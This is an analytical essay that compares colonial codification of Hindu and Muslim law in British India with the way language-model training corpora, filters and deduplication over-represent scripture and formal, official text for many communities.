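By 1793 pandits and maulvis were serving at every level of the Company's courts. The pandits' written opinions were less purely scriptural than the Judicial Plan implied. They drew on local custom, quick readings of the shastras, stories from the epics and some texts of doubtful origin. This irregularity annoyed British judges, but it brought some living practice into the courts.

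The government dismissed the pandits and maulvis from the courts in 1864. It thought that judges now understood the system well enough, and there were plenty of earlier decisions to follow. After that, judges looked up Hindu law in the translations and the law reports. If a pandit gave a poor opinion, his successor could give a better one, but a reported judgment was harder to correct because later judges followed it and people bought land, made wills and arranged adoptions on the assumption that it was right.

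Muslim litigants experienced a similar change. Officials relied on the *Hedaya*, a guide to the Hanafi school of Islamic law. Maulvis (Muslim scholars) chose the text and translated it from Arabic into Persian, and Charles Hamilton then translated it into English. Giunchi (2010), in *The reinvention of the sharī‘a under the British Raj*, argues that the Company's officers selected norms from various religious texts and tried to apply them consistently, whereas earlier judges had been flexible and attentive to context. Hanafi jurisprudence had been a source of moral guidance, social standing and legitimacy. The British turned it into an organised system for settling disputes, known as Anglo-Muhammadan law.

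Several Muslim communities on the west coast, including the Mapillas, Khojas and Memons, lived partly by custom. People who took the written law as the standard tended to dismiss such customs as un-Islamic borrowings from Hindus. But the legal scholar Flavia Agnes shows that people could also invoke custom to deny Muslim women rights that Islamic law gave them. A Muslim daughter might therefore have had good reason to prefer the *Hedaya* to her uncles' account of family custom.

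### Objections from Madras

British officials outside Bengal saw the problem early. F. W. Ellis, who served in Madras in the early nineteenth century, argued that governing the south required knowledge of customary law as well as shastra. He considered Jones's translation of Manu, the most famous of the smritis, a fine literary work of little practical use, since Indian jurists did not decide cases from a text without a commentary. He objected to the digest and to Colebrooke's two treatises because they represented northern or Bengali authorities. In Bombay, a regulation of 1827 went further and put local usage ahead of written Hindu and Muslim law.

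Nelson, the critic of Halhed's Code, made the harshest attack between 1877 and 1887. He said that the *Mitakshara* affected the conduct of ordinary Chettis, Maravans and Reddis, three southern communities, no more than "the Psalms of David" did, unless they ended up in court. He doubted that anyone in the Madras Presidency except a few lawyers had even heard of the book as a legal treatise. He wanted the government to appoint a commission to find out how much of the shastras people followed.

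Lewis Innes, a judge of the Madras High Court, replied in 1882 with a printed letter of 110 pages. He said that Nelson had his facts wrong, and that reopening settled questions would "unsettle titles and depreciate the value of property". The second point was a serious argument for keeping the court's rules even if they had never described anyone's practice. A family that had bought land under the court's version of Hindu law would suffer if a commission found twenty years later that the seller's caste had never followed it.

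Nelson's evidence had gaps too. Jain reports the criticism that he never measured how far people in Madras had adopted the shastras, or how often the courts there already applied custom. He relied on his experience as a district official. His remark about the Chetti also limits his case. If most people ignored the *Mitakshara* until they became litigants, the courts' mistakes may have left much everyday practice unchanged.

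### A widow's adoption and the proof of usage

By the time Nelson wrote, the empire's highest court had ruled that custom could prevail over text. The case concerned Ramnad, a large landed estate in the far south. Its holder died in 1830 without a son, and in 1847 his widow, Parvata, adopted her sister's younger son as his heir. The revenue authorities declared the adoption invalid, so the government would take the estate when she died. The court had to decide whether a Hindu widow in that region could adopt a son for her husband without his express permission.

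In February 1868, the Privy Council in London ruled in *The Collector Of Madhura v. Mottoo Ramalinga Sathupathy* (usually cited as Collector of Madura v Moottoo Ramalinga) that a Hindu widow could adopt a son without her late husband's authority if his relatives consented. The judges said that a European judge should ask whether the local school had accepted a doctrine and usage had sanctioned it, not whether it followed from the oldest texts. Under Hindu law, they said, "clear proof of usage will outweigh the written text of the law".

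The judges in this case began with two of what they called the highest European authorities, Colebrooke and the former Madras chief justice Thomas Strange, and then turned to the Sanskrit treatises. For usage they relied on the written opinions of pandits, one Madras decision of 1858 and some French cases. Nobody proved the usage by asking southern families what widows did. The judges also said that a court could reasonably reject a pandit's opinion if it conflicted with the translated works of authority. On their reading the southern treatises and the usage agreed, so they did not need their famous sentence about usage to decide the case.

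As a judge in 1801, Strange had written that the husband's consent was indispensable. In his textbook twenty years later, he said that in southern India the consent of the husband's kin was enough. The Privy Council accepted the later view, partly because he had since read translations and manuscripts that were unavailable in 1801. His account of the rule for southern widows changed because he had more texts, and the judgment doesn't suggest that the widows' own practice had changed.

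Historians therefore interpret the ruling differently. *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* presents it as a victory for custom, for which Ellis had laid the groundwork. Jain quotes only the part about the school that governs the district, and treats the ruling as the triumph of the schools Colebrooke invented. The judgment supports both readings, because it allowed for usage but left judges to look for it largely in books.

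Litigants who relied on custom had a heavy burden of proof. In an earlier case from Etawah in northern India, which the Ramnad judgment discusses, the Privy Council accepted that usage had relaxed the rules on adoption in many districts. But it did not find this proven for Etawah, so the requirement in the written texts that the husband authorize the adoption stood. Judges in other succession cases required clear evidence that a special custom was ancient and invariable.

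The Supreme Court of India's *Thakur Gokalchand Vs. Parvin Kumari* (1952) brings together many of the rules for proving custom, most of them from colonial decisions. Courts could not presume that custom governed a particular person, so the party relying on a custom had to prove that it existed and that it applied to him. People had to have followed it for so long, and so invariably, that they had evidently accepted it by common consent as the local rule. The court relaxed the English requirement that a custom be older than anyone can remember.

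The demand for invariability was especially hard for oral norms to meet. In the invented custody example, a grandmother claiming a custom in her favour would have faced eight contrary cases out of 20. A judge might then have found that no custom existed and applied the written law, even though the elders had reasoned consistently. A community that adjusted its rule to each family's circumstances was less likely to prove that rule in court than one that applied it mechanically.

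Proving a custom in court also took money. The Ramnad litigants had a vast estate to fight over, and 21 years passed between the adoption and the final ruling. In another essay, Cohn says that appeals, adjournments and counter-appeals ruined poorer litigants. A tenant who wanted to prove his caste's custom would have needed witnesses, records and a lawyer, whereas an opponent who relied on the *Mitakshara* could cite a book the judge already had.

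### Punjab, where officials asked

If the trouble came only from consulting the wrong texts, courts should have been able to avoid it by asking people about their customs. Punjab comes close to a test of this. The Punjab Laws Act of 1872 gave custom a place in disputes about inheritance and other family matters, and many of the province's agricultural tribes had customs that differed from both Hindu and Muslim law. Revenue officers questioned people they took to be authorities on local custom and wrote down the results in a public record called the *Riwaj-i-am*.

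This was an improvement on the *Vivadarnavasetu*, because the officers at least asked what Punjabi farmers did. But the record acquired much of the authority that the digest had had in Bengal. Courts generally treated an entry as strong evidence of the custom, and anyone who said it was wrong had to prove it, though how much proof they needed depended on the circumstances. If a village changed its practice after the officer's visit, anyone who followed the new practice had to argue against a government document.

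The officers had mostly heard from men. Judges eventually acknowledged this. The Supreme Court of India, citing Privy Council decisions of 1916, 1941 and 1944, said that the presumption in favour of an entry could fail if the entry harmed women or any other group that had had no opportunity to appear before the revenue authorities. The exception helped women who went to court and could afford to argue the point, but it did not add their account of the custom to the record.

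The 1952 case shows how badly the courts' idea of custom suited new situations. Gokal Chand, a Rajput, claimed the property of Ram Piari, a Gurkha woman, ahead of her daughter. He said that he had been her husband and that the custom of his district made him her heir. The judges did not believe that the two had married, and added that such a marriage would be too rare for any long usage to govern inheritance from it. Here the strict test protected a daughter from a weak claim. But a court that recognises only long usage cannot do what the Rolong chief did in 1969, when he used existing norms to decide a case that no rule covered.

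Judgments show only what happened to people who sued, so it is harder to tell how rigid custom became in Punjabi villages. Litigants could rebut an entry in the records, and judges were supposed to disregard an officer's remarks if they were only his opinion. The records therefore made change harder but not impossible. Asking people gave the courts a better source than Manu, but the answers still went out of date, as would testimony collected for a language model.

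Written custom did not always work against the weak. The historian Asoka Sen, who studied the tribal region of Chotanagpur in eastern India, argues that the British opened new opportunities for widows and daughters by redefining custom there. Male elders had made and upheld the older customs and had rarely consulted women.

### How much did the British invent?

Bhattacharyya-Panda calls the change from normative texts on conduct to legal codes an "invention of tradition". Kumbhar agrees and cites the Sanskrit scholar Sheldon Pollock's view that no South Asian state had ever enforced a uniform code across castes. Colebrooke's schools, the text written for Malabar, and the idea of a single "Hindu law" for a Bengali Brahmin and a Tamil farmer are all good evidence for this position.

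The pandits did not invent their material, however, and they had aims of their own. British officials seem to have chosen one topic in Jagannatha's digest, the ownership of land, which mattered greatly to a government that depended on land revenue. Derrett suspected that an English lawyer had supplied the questions. The Indian compilers answered in Sanskrit legal terms, but avoided saying whether princes who merely collected revenue for a higher power counted as kings, "from apprehension of offending very great persons".

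Other historians look beyond the early digests. Mitra Sharafi warns against making too much of the British obsession with scripture, because judges often used the texts as they saw fit. Chatterjee (2022), in *Uncolonised Islam*, calls the colonial "capture" of Islamic law one of the most coherently told stories in the history of colonial knowledge, and follows Islamic legal texts both within and outside the colonial system. Siddiqui, in *Islamic Law on Trial*, finds that Muslims in the colonial judiciary championed Islamic law and helped build a system that seemed legitimate to them and to the British. Qazis and muftis, Muslim judges and jurists, had lost most of their official standing, but Lhost shows that they were still important in administering law into the twentieth century.

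Some Indians also came to want a more textual religion for their own reasons. Giunchi points out that the British reliance on scripture coincided with Muslim reform movements that hoped to overcome political weakness by returning to a pure, unambiguous Islam based on texts. Hindu reformers and their orthodox opponents both argued from the shastras when they debated widow-burning, widow remarriage and child marriage. By then, many educated Indians cited scripture in their own arguments, as the judges did in court.

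The newer histories show that Indians as well as the British shaped Anglo-Hindu law, but the Indians most prominent in them are scholars, judges, reformers and legal practitioners, who could read and write. Their influence is not evidence that a Maravan farmer or a Malabar matriarch had much say, so the law could be largely the work of Indians and still misrepresent most Hindus.

The courts' reach was also uneven. Caste councils continued to settle most disputes about caste and kinship, while land disputes increasingly went to the state's courts. Giunchi also finds in case studies that the old flexibility survives in the practice of Islamic law. The written law probably had the most effect where property was at stake and one side could gain by taking the dispute to court instead of the council.

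## Which communities reach the training data, and through which texts

Language models learn from billions of documents, which in English or Russian cover almost every kind of writing. In most of the world's languages, the range of texts is about as narrow as the handful of translated books from which judges in British India learned Hindu law.

### How many languages get in

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. In 2021 it recorded a developed writing system for 4,065 languages and considered about 3,000 others probably unwritten. Few speakers may ever use a writing system that a linguist or missionary devised for their language. People whose first language has no writing system often read and write another language, such as Swahili or Hindi.

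*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a free, downloadable training corpus of the same name, built from 2013 to 2024 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The corpus contains about 5 billion documents in 1,868 "language-script pairs", so Uzbek in Cyrillic and Uzbek in Latin letters count separately. English is in a companion corpus.

Many of the corpus's 1,868 entries contain very few documents. Only 1,226 have more than 100, 474 have more than 1,000, and 203 have at least 10,000. Russian has 699 million, and together with Mandarin, German, Spanish and Japanese it makes up about half of the corpus. Latin is among the 80 largest entries, with about 1.5 million documents, but Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers, is not.

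*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, by Khanna and Li, tries to measure how well the online presence of 7,613 languages matches their strength offline. Its "vitality" score combines a language's number of first-language speakers with a rating, from 0 (international) to 10 (extinct), of how well the language is passing to the next generation and how much institutions support it. Its "digitality" score combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a catalogue of language archives, and the datasets and models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Khanna and Li standardise both scores and subtract vitality from digitality. A negative result means that a language is less present online than its strength offline would suggest.

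| Group | Vitality | Digital presence | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

These shares add up to 102%. Khanna and Li say they divided the languages at the median of each score, but at most half of the languages can be above a median, and the two high-vitality groups make up 60%. Their charts divide the languages at zero, so they may have used the average instead. They also describe the Invisible Giants, about 2,000 languages, as having millions of speakers. Most must have far fewer, since only a few hundred languages in the world have even one million.

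The label "stronghold" overstates how well these languages are represented in training data. The category covers a third of the 7,613 languages, or about 2,500. That is more than FineWeb2 contains, so hundreds of strongholds have no text in it.

The broad pattern is still believable. Khanna and Li find the under-represented languages mainly in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, and the number of speakers does not determine how much text exists. They acknowledge that they could not count private messages. A family may argue about a cousin's wedding every day in a WhatsApp group, in a language that hardly appears on the public web, and developers would have none of that text.

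### Seven in ten

Penedo and colleagues looked through documents in more than 500 languages and found that many corpora consisted almost entirely of pages from the Bible or Wikipedia. To measure this, they listed the websites that each low-resource language's documents came from, averaged the lists to find sites that recurred across languages, and labelled the most common ones by hand. They put about 40 sites in a Bible group and four in a Wikipedia group. These sites supplied more than half of the documents for 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script pairs, or about 70%. Most of this was Bible content, and Wikipedia made up only a small part of most corpora.

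A website's name is a rough guide to its content. The Bible group includes jw.org, where the Jehovah's Witnesses publish magazines as well as scripture, so an article there about getting on with one's in-laws would count as Bible content. But the researchers labelled only the most common sites, so a parish newsletter would not count, and the list has no Islamic, Hindu or Buddhist sites.

An audit of MADLAD-400, which researchers at Google also built from Common Crawl, gives some support. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024), a study of how language researchers use religious texts, reports that the auditors checked a preliminary version with 498 languages and noted "significant amounts" of Bible data in 141 of them, or 28%. They also found a lot of Jehovah's Witness material in 37 languages. The 28% is hard to compare with the FineWeb2 percentage, because "significant" is a looser standard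 than "more than half" and FineWeb2 includes many more very small languages.

The FineWeb2 figure may also partly reflect how the researchers sorted web pages by language. They used a program called GlotLID, whose training data for many small languages came largely from Bible translations, often the only clean text available. It probably identifies a page of scripture more reliably than a teenager's post in improvised spelling. If it misclassifies the post as a bigger language, the post ends up in the wrong corpus or in none. Penedo and colleagues mention both this problem and the lack of online text, but do not estimate how much each contributes.

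### What the count leaves out

The 70% is a share of languages, each counted equally, so it is a poor measure of the share of text. Only 474 pairs have more than 1,000 documents, so at least 846 of the 1,320 have 1,000 or fewer, too few to have much effect on a model trained on billions of documents. The researchers also counted documents rather than words, and one page may hold a verse while another holds a whole chapter.

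FineWeb2 is also only one corpus. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish the full contents of their training data, which may include licensed books and newspapers as well as web pages.

Counts of documents by language miss what people have written about a community in someone else's language, which is the largest gap for an argument about norms. Schapera, for example, wrote his magistrates' handbook on the Tswana in English, and Comaroff and Roberts also used English to describe what happened at the kgotla. A model asked about bogadi probably draws more on English sources like these than on anything in Setswana. It may give the stated rule if it relies on the handbook, or an answer in which much depends on how the husband behaved if it relies on the case studies. Even a perfect count of Setswana documents would not show which source it relied on.

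A community can therefore be almost absent from the training data in its own language but have a large presence in English, through the writing of ethnographers, judges, missionaries, journalists and perhaps some of its own members. The FineWeb2 result shows how little text developers have in which speakers of small languages discuss their lives in their own words, but it does not show what a model learns about those speakers from other people's writing.

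### Why developers use the Bible

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system from Meta for more than 1,600 languages and explains why the Bible was used to train it. Such systems learn largely from parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages. The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, and many of the translations are public under permissive licences. Translators also keep its chapter and verse numbers, so a program can pair John 3:16 in one language with John 3:16 in another without understanding either. With two newspapers, someone would first have to find the sentences that match.

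Alastruey and colleagues used about 600 million sentences of Bible text in roughly 1,600 languages in the main stage of their system's training. The only larger source was a multilingual dictionary project with some 2 billion entries in about 1,000 languages, but a dictionary contains few sentences about how people live. Tatoeba, a volunteer collection of example sentences, supplied about 25 million sentences in 500 languages. They also added web pages and PDFs, taking at most 50,000 documents per language from the collections they drew on.

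The Bible has also become a reference point for measuring both the amount of training data and translation quality. The researchers call a language "extremely low-resource" if it has between 1,000 and 40,000 parallel documents, which are mostly single sentences. They chose the upper limit because translation quality changes at about that point, which corresponds to a Bible plus at least one other source. They also test the system on the Bible in 1,560 languages, and suggest reserving the Gospel of John for testing because it differs most from the other Gospels. A developer who relied on this test alone would not know how well the system translates other material, such as an argument over cattle.

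Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that the Bible covers a very limited range of subjects, often in old and formal language, and that a model that learned to write this way would sound very unnatural. They also say that large multilingual corpora over-represent formal and religious writing at the expense of dialects and everyday speech. They commissioned new training text for 108 extremely low-resource languages and a new test set for 275 languages.

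Permission affects which texts developers use as much as convenience does. JW300, a corpus that researchers took from jw.org, has around 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, trained translation models on it until 2023, when it received legal advice that this infringed copyright. According to Hutchinson, Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused. A developer with a small budget can avoid this copyright problem by choosing a Bible translation with an open licence. Unlike the Bible, the transcript of a village hearing has no verse numbers and has not been translated into 1,600 languages, and the people in it may never have agreed to its publication.

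In August 2023 Hutchinson searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing. Repeated searches for "bible" returned between 1,920 and 3,890 results, those for "quran" between 291 and 547, and those for "vedas" between 22 and 51. Searches for "tao-te ching" found nothing. When the papers described the Bible, they mostly mentioned its availability, convenience, size and many languages, and rarely that it was religious. Of the 88 Bible papers Hutchinson read more closely, 48% concerned Indigenous languages.

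### Whose scripture is it?

Bible translations often came from outside the communities whose languages they used, unlike the smritis, which came from within Hindu society, though mostly from Brahmin men. For example, a missionary, William Pettigrew, first put Tangkhul into writing in 1897. The language has 150,000 to 200,000 speakers, most of them in Manipur in north-east India. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English*, Vashai and Maiti (2026) assembled what they believe to be the first large public collection of Tangkhul sentences with English translations. Roughly four-fifths of its 38,336 sentence pairs come from a Bible, and the rest come from stories and conversation.

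The smritis were at least statements by some Hindus about how Hindus should live. A translated Bible reflects Tangkhul norms only if the Tangkhul have adopted its norms as their own.

A Bible translation can still teach a model what local words mean. In Genesis 34, a man named Shechem offers to pay any bride-price that Dinah's family asks. A translator working in a society with bridewealth will probably use the local word for it. A model that learns the language mainly from this translation will then learn the word from a story about ancient Canaan, and perhaps never from a family's negotiations. The first letter to Timothy says that a church leader must be the husband of one wife. In a community where senior men often have several wives, the translation states a new rule in familiar language. Researchers quoted by Hutchinson similarly say that parallel Bibles help a translation system with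 "Cain fought with Abel" but not with concepts specific to one culture.

Some translations were meant to change a community's norms. Hutchinson distinguishes religions that seek converts, such as Christianity and Islam, from those that generally do not, such as Hinduism and Judaism. Protestants in particular wanted scripture in the language people spoke at home, which is a large part of why so many translations exist. The Kenyan human rights scholar Makau Mutua argues that because religion is part of Indigenous marriage, dance and storytelling, the spread of Christianity and Islam amounted to cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this description fits some cases but is perhaps too strong for others, because many communities adopted the new religion and changed it.

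Hutchinson gives examples of Indigenous communities adapting Christianity and its texts to their own customs and needs. The Anindilyakwa people of Groote Eylandt, in northern Australia, reinterpreted the missions' Christianity. Speakers of Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, apply their customs about the dead to recordings of Bible translations. Other communities have used Bible translations to keep a threatened language alive. Most Tangkhul are now Christians, so a model that associated Tangkhul marriage with church teaching would not be simply wrong, but it would miss what Tangkhul families do with that teaching and any older customs they follow alongside it.

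The data for the smallest languages are less like the British Indian case than one might infer from the 70% figure. Judges there had too much of one kind of text by Hindus about Hindus, whereas developers have hardly any text by the community about itself. The closer parallel would be a large language whose speakers have their own scripture. FineWeb2 has 22 million documents in Hindi and 62 million in Standard Arabic, which presumably include religious commentary and legal advice as well as recipes, gossip and family quarrels. Penedo and colleagues did not measure how much there is of each, so the claim that training text over-represents codified norms is still untested for the languages where the Indian history would be most relevant.

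### A test for religious bias

Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues at Meta (2023) tested whether models that learn a language from scripture start to sound like scripture. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, they trained a model to turn speech into text in 1,107 languages, using recordings of people reading the New Testament. The recordings totaled 44,700 hours, or about 40 hours per language, and most of the readers seemed to be men.

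To look for religious bias, the researchers listed the words that were at least twice as frequent in the New Testament transcripts as on the web. They then had the model transcribe recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences in 51 languages and counted how often the listed words appeared. For comparison, they did the same with models trained on readings of Wikipedia. The share of listed words was only 0.7 percentage points higher in the output of the model trained on scripture.

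The word lists were crude, as Pratap and colleagues admit. The English one contained "you", "that" and "they" as well as "christ" and "lord". A Mongolian speaker they consulted found that most of the words on the Mongolian list were ordinary. Only two words on the Persian list were religious, those for "Jesus" and "spirit", and the model wrote them four times where the comparison model never did. An average over so many ordinary words could hide a stronger effect on a few religious ones. But the model added only four religious words in the whole Persian test set, and the result is still evidence that narrow training text need not spoil a model for other uses.

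Speech recognition is an easy case, though, because the recording limits what the model can write. Suppose training alone makes a model favour "lord" over "load" by ten to one, but the sound fits "load" a thousand times better. The model will then favour "load" by a hundred to one. A chatbot answering a question about a widow's land has no recording to limit its answer. It may have a web page it has just looked up, but otherwise it has only the associations it learned in training. The Wikipedia sentences in Meta's test also had no particular connection with marriage or inheritance, so a model could pass it without having learned anything about either.

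### Does recorded speech change the picture?

Recordings could in principle supply what written text lacks. Developers can transcribe them for a training corpus or train a model directly on the audio. A radio phone-in about unpaid bridewealth, including the interruptions, would then become training data.

Far more recorded speech is available now than in the past. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024) audits nearly 4,000 public datasets, including 95 speech datasets in 260 languages. Early speech data came mainly from telephone calls, audiobooks and people who recorded sentences for researchers. Since 2018, internet video, especially YouTube, has been by far the largest source. YouTube has interviews with elders, wedding videos, sermons and complaints about relatives, so it is probably a better record of how people talk about norms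 than a collection of audiobooks. But people choose what to upload, and few families would post the argument in which they settled who inherited a house.

The new material is also very unequally distributed. Longpre and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language or country has an equal share and approaches 1 when one has everything. The coefficient stayed above 0.7 and did not improve significantly after 2013, although the number of languages kept rising. Organisations in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2% of the content. The audit classified speech datasets by source, language and licence, but not by topic, so it cannot show how many hours concern marriage or land.

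Adding speech data for small languages has often meant adding scripture. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) reports that scripture and other religious recordings are among the only speech available for these languages. They make up a substantial part of the training data for the speech models with the widest coverage, one of which includes more than 4,000 languages. Some of the recordings are not Bible readings. For part of its work, Meta used recordings from Global Recordings Network, a Christian mission whose material includes Bible stories, songs and evangelistic messages.

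Newer projects make the same choice. *DONDO* (2026), a set of speech recognition models for 27 language varieties, most of them African, relies mainly on recordings of people reading religious texts aloud. It reports that such recordings exist for unusually many languages, generally come with clear permission for reuse, and have carefully checked transcripts, but acknowledges that their vocabulary and speaking style differ from conversation. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a text-to-speech project for low-resource languages, checked that each scripture recording had a licence allowing others to share and adapt it. YouTube recordings rarely have such a licence. Longpre and colleagues found that 78% of the hours in public speech datasets came from sources with some restriction on commercial use.

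Africa also has other sources of speech data. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of earlier studies, lists radio archives, broadcast interviews, YouTube and volunteer recordings alongside New Testament readings and the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. The choice of source matters a great deal for Kikuyu, a Kenyan language. *DONDO*, which includes Kikuyu, relies mainly on religious reading, while *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) uses African Next Voices, a collection of scripted and unscripted speech. After cleaning, this collection provided about 213 hours of Kikuyu and 244 hours of Dholuo, another Kenyan language, each at least five times the average of 40 hours per language in Meta's New Testament data.

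Unscripted speech may not be about norms, and someone talking into a researcher's phone may be as formal as a Tswana elder explaining custom to a visitor. A speech recogniser also learns mainly which sounds go with which letters, so training one on Kikuyu conversation does not by itself teach a chatbot how Kikuyu families settle an inheritance. The benefit may be indirect, since *DONDO*'s developers intend their models as a starting point that others can adapt with a fairly small amount of transcribed speech. A model that learned Kikuyu from scripture could be trained further on a few hours of local radio, then used to transcribe years of phone-ins.

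## How filtering and later training favour formal and official statements

Suppose someone transcribes years of Kikuyu radio phone-ins and puts the text online, where Kenya's statutes on marriage and succession are also available. Before developers train a model on either, they usually run software that labels each document's language, discards pages that seem low in quality, removes duplicates and repeats some of the remaining text. Most of these steps probably favour the statutes over the phone-ins, though nobody designed them to do so. Removing duplicates is an exception, since it tends to have the opposite effect.

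### What developers may copy

Copyright law makes official text easier to reuse as training data. Anyone may reuse what US federal employees write for the government, but a blog post about a quarrel over an inheritance belongs to the blogger. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including US court decisions, federal regulations, patents and British parliamentary debates. They also transcribed more than 470,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube videos, which yielded about 19 gigabytes of usable text, compared with 77 gigabytes from one collection of court decisions. The corpus has few personal blogs, and a model trained on it did worse on several tests of everyday common sense than models trained on ordinary web pages.

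The corpus behind *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025), which avoids all copyright and licensing restrictions, is narrower still, consisting mainly of government documents, court opinions, company filings and patents. But openly licensed corpora are not always mostly legal text. In *The German Commons* (2025), about three-quarters of the text is in the public domain, and news and cultural works make up 97% of that. Legal and political documents can therefore make up at most about 28% of the corpus.

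### Which language is this?

Next, a program guesses each page's language, and its errors can put a page in the wrong corpus or in none. Penedo and colleagues also set a minimum confidence for each language in FineWeb2. For Swahili, the threshold that produced the best model discarded almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. Many of them were probably in other languages, but a page that mixes Swahili with English is also harder to classify than a translated statute.

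*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in English, using 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The researchers ran six quality filters and four language filters on another page from each site. The language filters gave pages from Asia the lowest scores for being English, even after the researchers allowed for topic. Some of these pages mixed languages, while others scored low because of the names of people and places in them. Such filters could remove a page by a woman in Johannesburg who writes in English about her lobolo negotiations and quotes her uncles in isiXhosa, but they would be much less likely to remove South Africa's marriage statute.

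Developers can correct some of these errors. For languages that the program often confused with others, Penedo and colleagues kept only pages containing words distinctive of the language. This filter was too strict for some English-based pidgins, so they also kept pages whose web addresses indicated the right language.

### Pages that look like an encyclopaedia

Quality filters began as simple rules about length, repetition, punctuation and common words. Penedo and colleagues set some of their cut-offs so that the worst tenth of Wikipedia pages would fail. A chat transcript with short lines and no full stops could easily fail too. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for phones, also removes texts with too high a share of words from a public list of obscenities. This rule is more likely to remove a record of a family quarrel than a civil code, because people swear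 more in quarrels.

Lucy and colleagues found that a widely used set of rules written for the Gopher model removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. When they kept only the tenth of pages that another filter scored as most similar to Wikipedia, 24% of the pages from law sites remained. A second Wikipedia-based filter, set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, removed about 20% of those by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". The law sites presumably belong mostly to law firms, so these figures are only indirect evidence about statutes.

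Other results in the study point the opposite way. The Gopher rules removed only 19% of pages from a group of bloggers' sites, the same share as for law. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to do better than individuals because organisations can pay editors, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Many organisations publish short, repetitive lists of products. A personal account written in full paragraphs could pass these filters quite well.

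Many developers now use a small classifier that imitates a larger model's ratings. One described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) scores pages from 0 to 5 on "adherence to academic topics and polished content". *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether style alone could raise such scores. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and three classifiers scored both versions. Rewriting moved between 5% and 7% of the pages from rejection to acceptance at a common cut-off of 3, depending on the classifier.

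More than nine in ten decisions stayed the same after the rewriting, so content still matters more than polish. The rewriting may also have changed some of the content. But a filter might reject a grandmother's own account of why she kept her daughter's children and accept it once it was rewritten as an article headed "Child custody in Tswana custom", which would probably leave out the quarrel she described.

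A statute might not score very well either. The German filters in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) select for coherence, factual density and pedagogical clarity, and statutes are rarely good teaching material. A textbook or a legal-advice page fits these criteria better. Schapera's handbook for magistrates would probably score higher than both the statute and the grandmother's words.

### A largely spoken variety of English

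African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training corpora for AAL, using a classifier trained on tweets. In most of the corpora, it flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with high educational scores, it flagged 0.0009%.

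Three native speakers with a background in linguistics then read 1,054 flagged texts from C4, an older web corpus. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts the classifier was least confident about, but in only 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The readers also thought that 51% of the texts with AAL features in the filtered corpus were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated Black speech. The corpora therefore contain less genuine AAL than the flagged share suggests, unless the classifier missed a lot of it.

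A comparison of C4 with and without its block list of offensive words shows that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as African American Language (AAL). Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAL. However, 11 of the 16 scored transcripts of natural conversation in AAL above AAL song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, and the researchers suggest that this scarcity may matter more than the filters.

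This is good evidence about what happens to a spoken variety, but not direct evidence about what happens to its speakers' norms. A page in AAL may be about cars, while a novel in mainstream English may describe a Black family's rules about respect for elders. AAL speakers also live in a country that produces a great deal of text about them. A community whose elders speak only Dholuo has neither advantage, so the result for AAL may understate what such a community loses.

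### Copies and repeats

Deduplication software finds groups of nearly identical documents and keeps one from each. Statutes, scriptures and famous judgments appear on many websites, whereas someone's account of a cousin's divorce usually appears once, so deduplication removes extra copies of the official texts and leaves the account in place. But the software compares wording rather than meaning, so if ten law firms summarise a statute in their own words, all ten summaries remain. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, treated two documents as duplicates only if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences.

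After removing duplicates, some developers repeat the documents that had been copied. *K2-V2* (2025) repeats a document three times if it had 2 to 5 duplicates, and ten times if it had more than 1,000. Penedo and colleagues object that the most-copied pages are generally of lower quality. They repeated groups of pages more, up to ten times, if more of the pages passed their quality filters. In French, pages that appeared only once and pages with very many copies passed less often, so they repeated pages with a moderate number of copies most. A family's story that appeared on one website would get no extra repetitions under either scheme.

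Other developers repeat documents with higher quality scores more often. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this works better than simply dropping the lower-scoring ones, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts the method with twenty quality tiers. *Repetition over Diversity* similarly found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered German corpus worked better than one pass over a larger mixture. A polished page is therefore more likely both to survive filtering and to be repeated during training.

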